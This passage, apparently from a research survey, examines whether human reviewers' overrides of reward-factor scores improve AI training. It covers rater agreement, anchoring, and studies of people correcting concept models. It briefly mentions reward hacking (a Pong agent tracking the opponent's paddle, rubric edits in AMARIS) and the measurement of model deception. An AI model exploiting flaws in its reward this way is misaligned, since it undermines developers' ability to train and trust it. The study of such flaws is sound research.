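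The method was tested with experts of varying quality. On artificial data, the simulated experts were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. With a perfect expert and λ below 0.05, the model left every final answer to the expert. As λ rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the model's own share of final answers rose from 30% to 83%.

Another test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images with class labels from real people. Pugnana and colleagues added 16 concepts and assumed that human labels for these were always right. With λ = 0, accuracy was 98.4% when the model could defer to humans on both concepts and classes, and 91.9% when it could defer only on classes.

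An experiment on CUB used a fallible concept expert. The expert's attribute values were generated randomly based on the certainty that CUB's annotators had recorded, but its species labels were always right. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and a model that could ask only about species did as well as one that could also ask about attributes.

The bird result is the most relevant to overrides, because reviewers correct a reward's factor scores and nobody can supply the true total. It suggests that fallible corrections may add little to a scorer that is already fairly accurate. Corrections worked better on one photograph of a sparrow. The model selected five of 112 attributes for an expert to label, some of them hard to see. The expert got some wrong, but the answers still changed the model's prediction from the wrong species to the right one.

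To apply this method to a reward, developers would need answers labeled with both a reviewer's values and reliable true values, so that the system could learn where the reviewer does better. They would also have to keep collecting such answers as training proceeds.

### How far people agree about text

For text factors, studies usually report how often raters agree, since measuring error would require a known right answer. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

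κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Fleiss's kappa extends this to more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings and graded scales.

Correcting for chance can greatly lower measured agreement. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model and a human annotator agreed on 86.8% of about 90 counselling dialogues, but κ, which corrects for chance, was only 0.327. Most of the dialogues were harmful, so the two would have agreed on about 80% by chance.

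Experts can agree well about honesty if they have a detailed definition. In *DECOR* (2026), two specialists labelled deception in 600 scenarios, looking for invented facts, concealed risks and vague framing. Their agreement (kappa) was above 0.80 in most subject areas but only 0.554 for answers about education. In *Four Bridges* (2026), three annotators classified an agent's behaviour in 24 runs of a multi-agent game. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.71, which the paper describes as within the conventional range for tentative conclusions.

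A language model can agree with human annotators almost as closely as they agree with each other. When annotators marked lies in the logs of 48 matches for *Lies We Can See* (2026), kappa was 0.792 between humans and 0.709 between humans and an LLM judge.

How much annotators agree about harm depends heavily on the material. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), annotators rated how harmful four models' outputs were. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.799 overall, but it ranged from 0.818 for GPT-4o's outputs to 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's.

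In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged the factual correctness of five language models' answers to clinical questions in German, using a core set of 200 items. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of verdicts on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612. Splitting an answer into small claims seems to improve agreement. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), three trained students checked 786 separate claims from biographies, agreed unanimously on 685 and reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.77. Biographical claims may also be easier to check than clinical answers.

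Helpfulness is closer to overall quality, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) provides some evidence on how well people judge it. Annotators compared outputs that the researchers had deliberately made better or worse, and preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. Their preferences reflected the intended differences more reliably than scores on expert-written rubrics did, and took less time.

Even with an expert rubric, raters can disagree on some items. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), three to five people graded student responses to a medical task. They were unanimous on 97.8% of responses for one yes-or-no criterion (alpha 0.968), but on only 43.5% for another in the same rubric (alpha 0.077). An average over the whole rubric would hide this difference, so developers would have to measure human error separately for each criterion.

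LLM judges are also more reliable on some criteria than others. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced human ratings on only some of the eleven criteria. Reviewers may therefore improve the scores for one factor while worsening those for another.

### What agreement implies for overrides

The break-even rule needs the reviewer's error rate, and converting agreement into an error rate takes strong assumptions. For the physicians, suppose that every answer has one right verdict, that all ten err equally often, and that their errors are independent. Two of them then disagree when exactly one is wrong, so

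1 − 0.841 = 2e(1 − e),

where e is each physician's error rate. The solution is about 8.7%. If physicians share misconceptions, they will sometimes agree on a wrong verdict, and the true error rate will be higher.

Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker LLM judge was wrong on 17.1% of medical criteria and their stronger one on 8.0%. In random checks, a physician who is wrong 8.7% of the time would be more accurate than the weaker judge but slightly less accurate than the stronger one. The comparison is rough because the physicians judged whether answers were correct, while the LLM judges applied rubric criteria.

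Harmlessness labels can be compared more directly. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and an LLM judge labelled the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers. All three agreed on 948 pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.72. One person marked 161 pairs as harmful, the other marked 103, and the judge marked 163.

Suppose the majority is right about each of the 102 disputed pairs. A and B must have disagreed on at least 58 of them to produce such different totals, so the judge was outvoted on at most 44, an error rate of no more than 4.2%. A reviewer has to make fewer errors than the judge to help. A agreed with the judge more often than with B, so B was outvoted more often than the judge was, and B's overrides would have added errors.

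But the majority may be wrong. If developers want B's narrower definition of harm, every change B made to the labels was an improvement. The data cannot show whether B or the majority is right, because that depends on how harm is defined.

High agreement also limits how much overrides can improve scores, because they change only the verdicts on which the human and the scorer disagree. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), trained annotators and an LLM judge agreed on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items. Replacing all of the judge's verdicts with the annotators' would correct at most 4.63% of them, even if the annotators were never wrong. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median agreement of 83% across 13 studies. At that rate, overrides could correct more verdicts but could also introduce more errors.

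Human agreement may fall during training as answers become more alike. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and a language model wrote rubrics used to rank the same clinical notes. In the first four experiments, the median rank correlation was 0.47–0.57 between clinicians and 0.34–0.44 between clinicians and the model. In the last three, when the notes had improved and their scores had moved closer together, it was 0.38–0.43 between clinicians and 0.42–0.46 between clinicians and the model. Reviewers who outperform the scorer early in training may therefore lose that advantage later.

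### Slips, disagreements and shared biases

Random flips are a reasonable model of slips, such as clicking the wrong box or overlooking a sentence. Adding reviewers can remove most of these errors. If three physicians each err independently 8.7% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong only about 2.1% of the time, though the review costs three times as much.

When annotators really disagree, a majority vote settles the label by ignoring the minority. In *DisaBench* (2026), annotators judged whether language models' answers harmed disabled people. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.31 on the harmful-or-safe label and 0.09 for answers that might express pity. When rating prompts, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability. A majority vote could therefore overrule the only annotator who recognises a particular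 harm.

Other disagreements are about where to draw the line between adjacent ratings. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators mostly disagreed about whether an output was "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful", and their ratings were almost never extremely different. Such a disagreement changes the reward only slightly on a graded scale, but it reverses the verdict if a rubric converts the scale to yes or no at that boundary.

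Such habits can be stable. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) profiles individual annotators, one of whom often chose "neutral" where the context suggested a stronger answer. Developers could estimate each reviewer's tendency from answers that several people have judged and adjust for it, but they would first have to decide whether it is a mistake or a legitimate point of view.

Shared bias is more dangerous for training than random error because it always pushes scores in the same direction. Suppose a reviewer adds 0.1 to the factuality score of every confident answer. With a factuality weight of 0.4, a confident answer gets 0.04 more reward than an equally factual but hesitant one. Over many groups, this teaches the model to sound confident. Random errors of the same size favour no style and largely cancel out.

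Presentation affects human judgements. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants who judged annotations sentence by sentence agreed with a human's and an AI system's about equally often. When asked for an overall preference, 43.9% chose the AI system and 23.4% the human. The study attributes this gap to style and structure. This is an argument for factor scores, since scoring specific qualities one at a time may reduce the bias.

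LLM judges have similar tendencies. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists preferences for long answers, confident statements and citations regardless of whether the content is correct. If the reviewer and the scorer share a bias, they agree on the wrong score and the reviewer leaves it uncorrected. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 LLM evaluators rated harmful stereotypes more consistently than people did, but this doesn't rule out a shared bias, which would also make ratings consistent.

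Overrides can still help where people and models have different biases. In one example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people preferred an answer with specific technical details, while preference models chose a vague one that listed broad topics. Developers can also test reviewers for bias. *JudgmentBench* rewrote the weaker outputs in 300 comparisons to reverse which output was longer, then had returning annotators judge the pairs. If reviewers' preferences change with length, they need better instructions before they override any scores.

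Park and colleagues studied more than independent flips. They deliberately mixed up neighbouring attributes, corrupted labels within groups such as wing colour, and flipped attributes only when the species label was also wrong. None of these errors depends on a misleading feature of the input, whereas a bias towards confident answers does.

In a test of machine-made labels, ChatGPT assigned CUB's attributes to each species, and its labels agreed with the human record only 21.8% of the time. A classifier trained on them still reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 57.7% when 10% of the human labels were flipped at random. This is probably because ChatGPT made the same mistakes for every photograph of a species, so the species remained easy to tell apart. However, the labels no longer matched the attribute names, so a reviewer who relied on those names could enter a true value and make the prediction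 worse.

### Factors without a single true value

A reviewer can't always determine a factor's true value from the answer alone. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines lying by comparing a model's statement with its belief. The benchmark estimates that belief by asking the model questions without pressure to deceive and checking that the responses are consistent. A model that says something false may believe it, or may know the truth and be lying. A reviewer who sees only the false answer can correct the factuality score but has little basis for changing the honesty score. Lowering the honesty score without evidence about the model's belief may penalise the same factual error twice.

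Even careful labels do not remove this uncertainty. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares an automatic monitor with the majority label of human annotators, excluding items the annotators found unclear. The monitor agreed well with the human labels, with an F1 score of about 0.92 on deceptive answers. But according to the paper, these responses have no ground-truth deception label, so agreement does not establish accuracy.

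In creative writing, more than one score for a factor can be right. *CraftAlign* points out that a writer can increase suspense either by delaying a revelation or by explaining less about the characters' motives. A clear moral may suit a children's fable but spoil a psychological thriller. People can probably correct a score for how explicit the theme is, but whether the theme is explicit enough depends on the genre and on taste.

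The German clinical study shows the same contrast within one group of experts. The physicians' agreement (alpha) was 0.598 when they judged whether answers were correct but only 0.208 when they rated how difficult the questions were. The same physicians did both tasks, so the low agreement on difficulty probably comes from the task rather than their training. A doctor's specialty may well affect how hard a question seems.

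People's standards also change as they work. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which evaluators added, split and revised their criteria as they saw more outputs. The same reviewer may therefore override two scores for the same factor using different standards. Clearer definitions help, since vague criteria lower agreement between raters. Developers could also ask reviewers to later rescore some early answers, to see whether their standards have changed.

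When people reasonably disagree, developers can enter the average of several judgements. If 60% of the relevant people would call a joke harmful, a harm score of 0.6 represents them better than one reviewer's 0 or 1. Developers still have to choose whose opinions count, however many people they sample.

Another option is to ask reviewers to compare answers. A reviewer who cannot say whether an answer deserves 0.6 or 0.7 for helpfulness may still know that it is more helpful than another, and the *JudgmentBench* results suggest that people compare answers better than they apply rubrics. Group-based training depends on differences between rewards, so these judgements could be enough to correct the order of two answers, though they would not show how large the difference should be.

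## Studies in which people made the corrections

Collins and colleagues first collected values from people, then fed them into models. An overseer instead reads the scores, decides which ones look wrong and changes those. Few experiments have let people do this. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) describe their study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, as the first in which people and a concept bottleneck model worked on a task together.

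### Clinicians and blackjack players

Twelve consultant and trainee doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged whether the skin lesions in ten photographs were malignant melanomas or seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless. They saw the model's diagnosis as a second opinion, which was right for seven of the ten images, along with its values for 22 clinical signs. They could change each value with a slider, and the model's diagnosis updated immediately. Half of the clinicians also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the model.

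In the other study, 104 people, most of them university staff or students, played 15 games of blackjack each. In all but the first game, a model suggested whether to take another card, stop or surrender. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Furby and colleagues made one of their two models less accurate by training it on cards with unusual aces and sevens and then using it on ordinary cards. Some players saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the concepts. Fifty-two of the players could change the concepts.

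The paper at one point gives the two models' accuracy at choosing moves as 99.8% and 96.4%, but its description of the models shows that these are concept accuracies. The models chose the right move 98.9% and 81.3% of the time. The error makes the players seem more distrustful of the weaker model. They agreed with 74.6% of its suggestions, which is about 22 points below the misreported accuracy but only 7 below the actual one.

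Seven of the 12 clinicians made a total of 93 corrections, and two of those seven made almost 60 of them. Of the 52 blackjack players who could make corrections, 23 did, for a total of 243. People made no corrections in most cases. The corrections covered only 32 of the 120 diagnoses and about 60 blackjack moves. In the cases they corrected, people changed two or three concepts on average, and they changed some concepts more than once.

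Many of these changes were experiments to see how the model would respond. Furby and colleagues count a change as an error correction if the person changed the concept only once in that case and moved it close to 0 or 1. By this definition, 45 of the clinicians' 93 changes and 160 of the players' 243 were not error corrections. Over time, the players made fewer changes to concepts that the model had right, but they kept making about two per case to concepts that it had wrong.

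Concept values mostly became more accurate, but decisions hardly improved. Clinicians who made corrections diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who made none (p = 0.46, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). Among the players, the averages were 84.7% with corrections and 83.3% without. The paper's table swaps these two labels, which must be an error because all four subgroups that made corrections scored above 83.3%. The players who made corrections did not do significantly better than those who could have but didn't (p = 0.195) or those who had no way to (p = 0.27).

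The studies were too small to rule out a useful benefit. Judging by the standard errors, the true difference could be about ten points in either direction for the clinicians, and from 3 points worse to 6 points better for the players. People also chose whether to make corrections, and those who did may have been more motivated or less sure of the answer. The two possibilities would bias the comparison in opposite directions.

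Seeing the concepts did seem to help. Players who saw them but could not change them chose better moves than players who saw only the suggestion (p = 0.042). The best group, at 91.0%, had the accurate model and no sliders.

### Why better values did not produce better answers

Furby and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the model's own answer after people changed its concepts. For rewards, this accuracy matters more than the person's final decision. A clinician can ignore the model's diagnosis, but a reviewer who corrects a factor score can't override the combiner's output, which goes straight into training. The model's accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell. Only the inaccurate blackjack model did as well or better after corrections.

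The paper's explanation is that the model weighs concepts differently from people, so people correct values that have little effect on its answer. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered the diagnosis. The paper also cites a study in which the concepts people identified varied widely and were less useful to a model than the ones it had identified itself. Similarly, an overseer correcting reward-factor scores could spend time on factors with small weights.

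This could explain why the answers didn't improve, but not why some got worse. A simpler explanation for the accurate blackjack model is that 99.8% of its concept values were already right, so almost any change was bound to be a mistake or an experiment. For the skin model, even perfect corrections might have helped little, because in Shin and colleagues' simulations on the same kind of data, correcting all 22 signs still left an error of about 29%.

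### A larger test with emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, criticise the blackjack study for its small groups, 13 people in each, and for using sliders for concepts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's cards are worth 10. (To correct a wrong total, a player may have to switch one such concept off and another on. Halfway through, the model is looking at an impossible hand.)

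Bogani and colleagues ran two larger studies with 705 participants in total. In one, participants decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart by features such as a striped chest. The researchers used only six concepts per task, to keep the mental effort low, and checked the sparrow concepts by hand for every photograph. Each participant judged ten items, two of which the model got wrong, and received no feedback.

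Bogani and colleagues assigned people to four kinds of support at random:

| Support from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Suggested answer | 81% | 79% |
| Suggested answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Suggested answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Comparing the last two rows is the best available test of what overrides add, because the people who could make them were chosen at random. Overrides added at most one point, and the difference was not significant in either study.

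About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (36% with the emails, 35% with the sparrows). Excluding them raises the last group's accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the suggested answer alone. People also judged sparrows more accurately when they had changed at least one concept (88%, against 79% when they had changed none), but there was no such difference for the emails (82% and 83%). Bogani and colleagues concede that people who interact may be more motivated. They doubt that this explains the whole gain, since excluding the inactive people made no difference for the emails. But motivation could easily matter more for the sparrows, where the task is unfamiliar and looking closely helps.

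People were more likely to change wrong concept values than correct ones. With the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the correct ones. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones.

Even so, such reviewers could leave a set of scores with more errors than before. Suppose a scorer gives 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts and 100 are wrong. At the sparrow rates, reviewers would fix 33 verdicts and spoil 45 of the 900 right ones, for a total of 112 errors. At the email rates, they would fix 22 and spoil 81, for a total of 159. If ε is the scorer's error rate, these reviewers reduce the number of errors only if

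ε × (share of wrong values changed) > (1 − ε) × (share of right values changed).

That requires a scorer that is wrong more than 13% of the time at the sparrow rates and more than 29% at the email rates. The weaker judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments was wrong on 17.1% of criteria, between those two thresholds.

The calculation probably underestimates the reviewers, because some of their changes to right values must have been experiments like those of the blackjack players. But most reward factors are partly matters of opinion. Judging whether an answer is helpful is more like judging whether an email puts its reader under time pressure than like checking a sparrow's chest for a stripe. Checking whether one specific claim is factual is closer to the sparrow task.

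### Edits that worked

Two other kinds of human edit have produced clearer gains. *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that recommends research papers and describes each user's interests as a list of topics, such as "sentiment analysis". Twenty computer science researchers used it for 20 to 25 minutes each. They could add, delete or rename topics, and tell the system to focus on some topics or exclude others. Afterwards, the papers they wanted to read ranked higher in the recommendations, with an improvement of 20% to 47% depending on the measure.

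These figures are weak evidence of how well people correct errors. The researchers had already cleaned up their profiles, deleting about five topics and adding one on average, before the system produced the baseline list. The 20–47% gains therefore came from the steering that followed, which was mostly selecting topics. In a comparison system without topics, users could only exclude papers from the set used to make recommendations. Their gains were still 18–40%, not significantly different from those in the first system.

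The users were also the authority on their own interests. If a researcher says she isn't interested in sentiment analysis, nobody can show that she is mistaken, so her error rate on that value is practically zero. A reviewer who scores honesty doesn't have that authority. The closest equivalent is a reward meant to capture one user's taste, since that user could correct factors such as verbosity or tone with the same confidence.

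*CLEAR* (2026) describes a deployed recommender system in which a user's edits to their interests continue to take precedence over what the system infers. The corrections therefore persist, although nobody retrains the ranking models. A reward system could likewise store a reviewer's verdict and reapply it whenever the same or a nearly identical answer came up again.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked people to edit the weights instead of individual values. In one of their nine scenarios, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, so the classifier learned to treat a cat as evidence for a keyboard. The test photographs contained no cats. Thirty volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to remove.

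The 30 volunteers removed an average of 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain came from people's choices. An algorithm that used the test results to pick the best concepts to remove reached 74.0%, and retraining on the new kind of photograph reached 82.4%. Each volunteer improved the classifier on average across scenarios, but only eight improved it in every scenario.

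Each removal affected every later photograph. The volunteers needed only common sense about what should count as evidence, and did not have to inspect any pictures. People could judge the weights of a reward in the same way, for instance by asking whether length should raise the reward for a maths answer. However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built every scenario around a misleading association, so their volunteers had something to find. They also gave one version of the classifier a side channel. In controlled tests where they removed the misleading concept themselves, the edit gained 5.8 points with the side channel and 9.3 without it. They suggest that the side channel still held some information about the unwanted concept.

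In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra add a second step after experts remove a concept. Their method turns the experts' decision into labels for individual training examples and retrains the model to reduce its remaining reliance on that concept. It outperformed earlier retraining methods in tests with both real and automated expert feedback.

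### How many values people will look at

In earlier research that Furby and colleagues cite, participants preferred to see 32 concepts or fewer. Furby and colleagues therefore put their 22 clinical signs in a scrolling list, so that clinicians did not see them all at once. Most of the reward designs in the earlier sections are within this limit, with at most 20 factors or criteria, but Gaebler and colleagues' rubric has 329 items.

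A preference for short lists does not show how many values people can check well. The clinicians saw 22 values and changed two or three when they changed any. Bogani and colleagues' participants saw only six concepts and left at least two-thirds of the wrong values in place, partly because a third of the participants never changed anything. The others would then have caught about half of the errors in the sparrow task and a third in the email task.

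In group-based training, a reviewer also has to compare several answers. Scoring 16 answers on ten factors each gives 160 values per prompt, so an interface would have to show only some of them.

### Seeing the machine's score first

People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to guess closer to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this on a task much like reviewing an LLM judge. Their 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations, on topics such as vaccination in New York, and marked which themes each contained. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. These suggestions appeared as plain text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or as options already highlighted on the form.

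The annotators largely adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They also felt more confident, but they didn't work faster. They took 54 seconds per New York excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although part of the extra time may have been for answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than before, so they were probably still reading.

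When Schroeder and colleagues scored language models against labels from annotators who had seen suggestions, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The experiment doesn't show that the suggestions made the labels worse, since several labels could be reasonable for the same excerpt. Developers who estimate a scorer's error rate from the number of overrides would similarly underestimate it, because reviewers who see the scores first will leave more of them unchanged.

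For graded scores, a simple model gives an idea of the damage. Suppose a reviewer would independently give a score of t, sees the scorer's value s, and enters

v = (1 − α)t + αs,

where α is the strength of the pull towards the machine's score. In the earlier example with four answers, the overseer cut answer A's factuality score from 0.9 to 0.2, just below the level at which training starts to discourage A. With α = 0.1, the overseer would enter 0.27. This removes 90% of the error, but training would still encourage A slightly.

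At the email rates, reviewers introduce more errors than they fix unless the scorer is very poor, so anchoring could reduce the total number of errors by making reviewers more reluctant to change values. Anchoring does the most harm when the reviewer is much better than the scorer, which is also when developers have the most reason to pay for a review.

Following a machine's advice too readily is a related problem. In a study that Furby and colleagues cite, people often agreed with an image classifier whether or not it was right, and letting them choose which part of the image it should focus on made little difference to their accuracy (72.7%, compared with 73.6% for people who saw fixed predictions). Furby and colleagues see over-trust in their own results too, but their figures do not establish it. On the images where clinicians made no corrections, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the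 time, although it was right on only 70% of the images overall. Clinicians would naturally leave the sliders alone when the model seemed right, so it may have been right on more than 70% of the images they left uncorrected.

People may be less likely to accept a model's wrong prediction if they can also see the concepts behind it. When the email model suggested the wrong answer, 55% of people who saw only the suggestion still answered correctly, compared with 68% of those who also saw the concepts. This supports showing reviewers the factor scores as well as the reward. But reviewers could still anchor on a wrong factor score unless they can see what it is based on.

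### Trained reviewers of reward factors

Professional reviewers should do better than these participants, a third of whom skipped the checking. Checking scores would be the reviewers' job, so they would not skip it at that rate, and practice with a clear definition should raise the share of errors they catch. Developers can measure that share by adding to the queue some answers whose scores are known to be wrong. They should also add correctly scored answers, because a reviewer who lowers every score would catch every inflated one.

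People will probably keep experimenting, since changing a value and watching the result is a sensible way to learn how a reward works. In a classifier, such a change does no harm once the person has made a decision, but in training, a trial value that someone forgets to undo becomes part of the reward. An override interface therefore needs a place to try out values that is separate from the training scores, and a separate step for submitting a correction.

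Of these findings, anchoring seems the most likely to carry over, because labelling text next to a language model's suggestion is almost the same task as correcting a scorer's values. The annotators in that experiment were crowd workers, and experts may hold to their own judgement more firmly. As a precaution, developers can have reviewers enter a value before they see the scorer's. This takes time on every score, including those that were right, but it produces independent labels that developers can use to measure and retrain the scorer.

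Hiding the score from reviewers does not help if they know that they only receive answers with suspiciously high scores. They may mark down good answers because they expect to find something wrong. Adding randomly chosen answers to the queue would make this less likely.

Developers can test how strongly a score influences their reviewers. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested this with language models, which graded an answer from 0 to 5 either with no history or with an earlier score that the experimenters had drawn at random from below 4. The models were not told that the score was random, so any average difference between the two conditions measures the influence of the added information. A third condition mentioned a revision but gave no score, which separates the effect of the number from the effect of mentioning a revision. The same test with human reviewers would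 need only a small set of practice answers, kept out of training so that the false scores could not affect the model.

Explanations for each score could help reviewers or mislead them. In the writing tool by Bai and colleagues, a language model scores a text on several criteria and takes the weighted sum, much like a rubric reward. Users can click on a criterion to ask why it got its score and not a higher one. In experiments with 48 people revising texts and 36 people writing rubrics, users found this tool more helpful and easier to control than simpler feedback, and gained more confidence. But the experiments tested whether the texts and rubrics improved, not whether people noticed wrong scores. Reviewers can check a justification that quotes the relevant sentence, but one that only sounds plausible could make a wrong score more convincing. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also became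 more confident as they followed the machine.

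## Corrections made while a model is being trained

None of the people in those experiments corrected a reward while a model was learning from it. Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come much closer in *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*. They let an expert change a language model's score before it entered the reward used to train a controller, although that controller ran a simulated power grid. Several recent systems for training language models let people correct other things, such as the wording of the criteria, the weights, or the labels behind the scores.

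### An expert beside a power-grid controller

The operator of a power grid has to decide, hour by hour, how much each generator should produce to meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading a line or breaking another technical limit. Tu and colleagues trained a small neural network to make these decisions on two standard simulated grids, one with 30 buses (the points where generators, lines and consumers connect) and one with 118.

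The reward at step t had two parts:

r_t = β r_t^env + α Φ_t.

The physics simulator supplied r^env, which fell as generation became more expensive and as the controller broke limits on line load, voltage, reactive power or how fast a generator could change its output. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied the score Φ by comparing the controller's decision and the outcome with operating rules written in ordinary language, some of which are hard to turn into a formula because they depend on context. The constants α and β weighted the two parts.

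The language model scored only one step in every K, and each score applied until the next one. A misjudged score could therefore enter the reward K times. The published formulas carry forward the language model's own score, so it is unclear whether an expert's correction also lasted until the next score.

The expert did not watch every step, but typically reviewed the scoring after severe or repeated violations of the physical limits, a run of low scores, or a mismatch between the score and what had happened on the grid. For each review, the expert received a summary of recent steps and a note in which a language model assessed whether the scoring had been reasonable and consistent and suggested what to inspect first. The expert could then change the current score (an override) or revise the scoring rubric (a persistent correction).

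Tu and colleagues describe the expert as human, but their text does not identify the person or say how many reviews took place. They compared three ways of training the controller and tested each result on ten simulated days:

| Grid | Reward used in training | Limits broken | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | Physics only | 7.41% | 577 |
| 30 buses | Physics and language model | 4.26% | 555 |
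| 30 buses | Physics, language model and expert | 2.53% | 613 |
| 118 buses | Physics only | 9.61% | 212,000 |
| 118 buses | Physics and language model | 9.33% | 142,000 |
| 118 buses | Physics, language model and expert | 8.29% | 178,000 |

On the small grid, expert review cut violations by about two-fifths compared with the language model alone. If the published standard deviations describe variation across the ten test days, this difference is far too large to come from the choice of days. On the large grid, where the language model alone had hardly reduced violations, expert review cut them by only about a ninth, which is roughly two standard errors.

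All the runs used the same random seed, so the comparison does not show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training. Reinforcement learning results often vary a good deal from run to run, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

The reviewed controllers cost more to run than those trained with the language model alone, by about 10% on the small grid and 25% on the large one. Tu and colleagues call this a limited sacrifice for safety. Given the extra cost, the expert may mainly have shifted the balance between cost and caution, which developers could also do by raising the penalty for violations in r^env. A fair comparison would raise that penalty until the costs matched and then count the violations.

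A program might have done part of the expert's work too. The review triggers already detect when the language model's score disagrees with the simulator, so a simple rule could lower the score whenever that happens. Tu and colleagues did not test such a rule in any of the three configurations. They also did not test overrides separately from rubric revisions, so overrides may have contributed little to the gain.

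The pattern of violations during training is weak evidence about whether the expert revised the rubric or made one-off overrides. Early on, the run with the expert sometimes had more violations than the run without. Later, violations in the run without the expert rose again several times, which Tu and colleagues attribute to the language model underestimating dangerous conditions. Violations in the run with the expert stayed lower and steadier. A revised rubric would explain this lasting improvement at least as well as a series of one-off overrides.

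### Why a grid is easier to oversee than a chatbot

The simulator computes whether the controller has overloaded a line, so the expert can be called at the right moment and has a reliable result to check the score against. But when a language model invents a painter, nothing in the training system flags the error unless another model detects it.

The physics part of the reward, r^env, also penalizes a controller that breaks limits, even when the language model's score is wrong. A rubric reward for medical answers often has no such second source, so a wrong verdict affects training with no other reward term to offset it.

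The expert had only one score to correct, which avoids the difficulty of several factor scores whose errors partly cancel out. There were also few scores to read. If K were 100, for example, the language model would have given 500 scores over the 50,000 steps of training, and each score would have affected 0.2% of the rewards. One person could read them all in a few days.

The learning algorithm, TD3, makes corrections last longer as well. It stores past steps in a memory and learns from them repeatedly. Since the memory had room for 200,000 steps, it never had to discard any. At each step the algorithm draws 256 stored steps, and if it draws them uniformly, it uses a reward stored at step 10,000 about

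256 × ln(50,000 / 10,000) ≈ 410

times before training ends. In the GRPO run described earlier, by contrast, each reward had a single chance to affect the model. An override therefore fades more slowly in a system like TD3, and so does a mistaken one.

The expert saw the existing score and a machine-written opinion of it before making a judgement, which invites anchoring. This problem would easily carry over to language models. The triggers based on physical violations offer some protection because they do not depend on the language model's opinion, but a reviewer of honesty scores would not have that protection.

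### Changing the criteria instead of the scores

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system in which agents that play Atari games describe the screen in terms of objects and relations, such as the distance between the player and the ball. An expert can add a weighted sum of these concepts to the reward or remove a concept that the agent should not use.

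In Pong, the opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball, so an agent can score well by watching the paddle instead of the ball. Ordinary agents that had learned to do this could not even catch the ball when the opponent was invisible. Removing the opponent's position from the relevant concepts before training forced the agent to rely on the ball, without anyone having to correct it at every frame.

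OpenAI took a similarly broad approach to its models' mentions of goblins, dropping a whole reward signal instead of correcting the scores of individual answers.

For language models, the obvious way to make such changes is to edit the criteria of a rubric. In *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models do this during training. One model scores the answers and looks for signs of reward hacking and for flaws in the criteria that may have encouraged it. Another summarizes these analyses for each training step, searches a memory of earlier summaries and edits, and decides whether to change the rubric. It can add, delete, reword, reweight, merge or split criteria. The memory is meant to keep it from repeating an edit that failed or undoing one that worked.

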